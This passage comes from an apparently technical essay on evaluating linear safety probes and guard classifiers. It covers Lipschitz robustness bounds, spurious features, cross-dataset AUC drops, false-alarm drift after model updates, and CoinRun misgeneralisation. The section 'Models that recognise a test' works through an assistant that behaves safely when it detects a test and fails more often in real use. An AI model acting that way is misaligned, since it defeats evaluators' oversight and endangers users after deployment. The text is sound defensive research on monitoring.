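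Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that the problem isn't specific to minimum-norm solutions or to linear models. Their theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit change in its input. Take inputs with d coordinates and a typical length of 1. If a model with p parameters has a training loss below σ² − ε, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

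(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The proof starts with a single function that has Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, such a function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like roughly eᵖ separate functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the formula for L.

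For a linear interpolator, p equals d and ε equals σ², so the formula gives σ√n, which matches the calculation above. A smooth fit takes about nd parameters, or 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts with 4,096 activations each. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level can also avoid the problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions of the law, including one to common classification losses.

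For a linear probe, changing the activations by a vector of length ε moves the score by at most ε‖w‖, whether or not the inputs are Gaussian. An engineer can therefore run a held-out test and count a prompt as a failure unless its score is on the correct side of the boundary by more than ε‖w‖. The binomial limit then covers prompts from the same source under every change to their activations of length up to ε.

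### Exact fits and features that don't last

A detector may also rely on features that go with harm in the training data but not elsewhere. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study this with two training datasets. Each input is

x = y·c + yθ·s + noise,

where y is the label, c and s are fixed perpendicular vectors, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ in every direction. The core feature c always indicates the label. The spurious feature s does so with a strength θ between −1 and 1 that differs between datasets. In safety data, c might be harmful content and s a style of phrasing that one team of prompt writers used only for harmful requests.

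The robust error is the highest error rate over all values of θ. For weights w, the error rate at a given θ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds

(⟨w, c⟩ + θ⟨w, s⟩) / (τ‖w‖).

If w responds at least as strongly to s as to c, this quantity is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the classifier does no better than chance there.

Wald and colleagues prove that for some choices of the parameters, with more than 65 examples in each dataset, every learning method that separates the training data with a positive margin has a robust error of at least 1/2 with 99% probability. A method that doesn't fit the data exactly can get the robust error below any chosen target on the same data. The classifier w = c would separate the data and have a low robust error, but no method can reliably identify it from the training examples.

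To see why, suppose that θ is 1 in one dataset and 0 in the other. In enough dimensions, only the part of w that is a weighted sum of the training inputs affects predictions. A learner could avoid s by using only the second dataset. An interpolator must also fit the first, so it has to give weight to those examples, all of which contain s. If s is strong enough compared with c, s dominates the result.

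The successful method trains a separate classifier for each dataset, using half of its examples. It then uses the remaining examples to combine the two classifiers, requiring positive examples from both datasets to get the same average score. This step fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise the examples. In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, Wald and colleagues also tried five published methods for ignoring spurious features. These helped in low dimensions, but once they could fit the training data perfectly, their robust accuracy fell to that of ordinary training.

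The theorem shows that such data can exist, but not that safety data look like this. Some evidence does come from real images of water birds and land birds, where the background usually matches the bird. A penalty for unequal error rates across backgrounds worked only until the classifier had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate. The two-step method reduced the inequality by about 20% on average, however many features it used.

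### Probes on datasets they haven't seen

Experiments on language models suggest that probes pick up features of particular datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained probes on the other 17 and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one) was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC on unseen datasets was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower than in ordinary cross-validation.

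A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations in 89% of cases. The dataset's identity is a useful shortcut when its prompts are all malicious or all benign, as they were in 11 of 17 datasets after Fomin merged two closely related ones. But the gap was also large for datasets that contained both kinds. Common remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify a dataset, didn't close the gap.

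Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a much larger drop. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions, then tested it on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the probes for two of the seven models classified correctly.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same source | HarmBench | AdvBench |
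|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

One of these probes made no error on its held-out test and then missed 83.5% of the prompts in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these harmless prompts. When a paraphrase changed the structure too, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which are innocent questions containing alarming words.

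The two studies aren't directly comparable. Fomin trained on far more varied data, which probably helps. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can rank harmful prompts above benign ones and still miss them all if every score falls below the threshold.

A change to the prompt can recover part of the loss. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and probed the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B's AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91, while the gain was small for Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUC was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as asking about malicious intent, so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

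New input formats also cause errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *UniGuard* (2026) tested fine-tuned guard models on several kinds of input. One model that was good at checking compliance with written policies failed on records of AI agents at work, while a model specialised in agents was weaker on policies. Training on several formats at once gave more even results. People trying to evade a classifier can produce even larger shifts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that one guard model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

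### The same prompts after a model update

Updating a language model changes its activations, so a probe's inputs can change even if users keep sending the same prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the model, using 16 public updates.

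In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so an engineer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the changes. This can happen when an update shifts every score by the same amount. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with 1% false alarms is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged but puts 15% of benign prompts above the threshold.

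This failure is easy to detect and repair. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored benign prompts. In the first group of updates, across all the layers they examined, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. Choosing a new threshold from the same prompts brought the rate back to its target without any new labels. Even so, the probe may catch fewer harmful requests than it did before, and measuring that requires labelled harmful prompts.

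The engineer can also recompute the width bound by running the original labelled prompts through the updated model. The old weights no longer fit the labels exactly, so the engineer must use the version of the bound that allows nonzero training loss. The recomputation also requires that the developer didn't use those prompts for the update.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Plaut also describes this as a distribution shift. If a system behaves well only under supervision, its good behaviour doesn't generalise to unsupervised situations, whatever its internal goals.

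Suppose an assistant recognises 95% of test prompts as tests and handles all of them safely, but mistakes the other 5% for real use and fails on 10% of those. Its failure rate on the test is then 0.5%. It has a 22% chance of passing 300 test prompts without a failure, a result that would support an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. If it recognises all deployment prompts as real use, it fails on 10% of them. More test prompts of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

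A linear probe can't recognise a test and change its behaviour, since it applies the same weights to every input. But a language model that recognises a test may represent it differently from an ordinary request, so a probe reading that model may receive different inputs in testing and in use.

The engineer can avoid the problem by drawing the test prompts at random from real traffic and judging the responses afterwards, so that nothing in the prompts distinguishes the test from normal use. However, any failures the test finds will already have happened in real use. This method also doesn't help if the system reacts to signs of supervision outside the prompt.

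### Where a held-out test fails too

A held-out test on the training source misses all of these problems, just as the width bound does. Other measurements can reveal them:

| Problem | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| More variance in the tail | Unlabelled prompts from deployment |
| Sensitivity to small changes | The norm of w, for a linear probe |
| Features specific to the training datasets | Labelled prompts from other sources |
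| An update to the language model | Stored prompts, scored again |
| Recognition of tests | A random sample of real use |

Labelled prompts from one new source support a claim only about that source. For a claim about new sources in general, each source counts as one trial. If a single probe passed on 17 new datasets, the number Fomin used for evaluation, the 95% upper limit on the share of sources where it fails would be 16%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the probe to pass on about 300 datasets without a failure. Both limits assume that the datasets are a random sample of the sources the probe will be used on, and nobody has a list of future sources to sample from.

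Plaut argues that more varied training data can't remove the problem entirely, because the world changes and training data can leave the right behaviour ambiguous. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to collect it about 95% of the time. Running to the right-hand end fitted the training data as well as collecting the coin did, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

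Plaut therefore wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help. In CoinRun, however, several established detection methods did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because a small coin in a new place changes little of the image. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm for data that aren't independent and identically distributed, but only if the true theory of the world is among those the system starts with.
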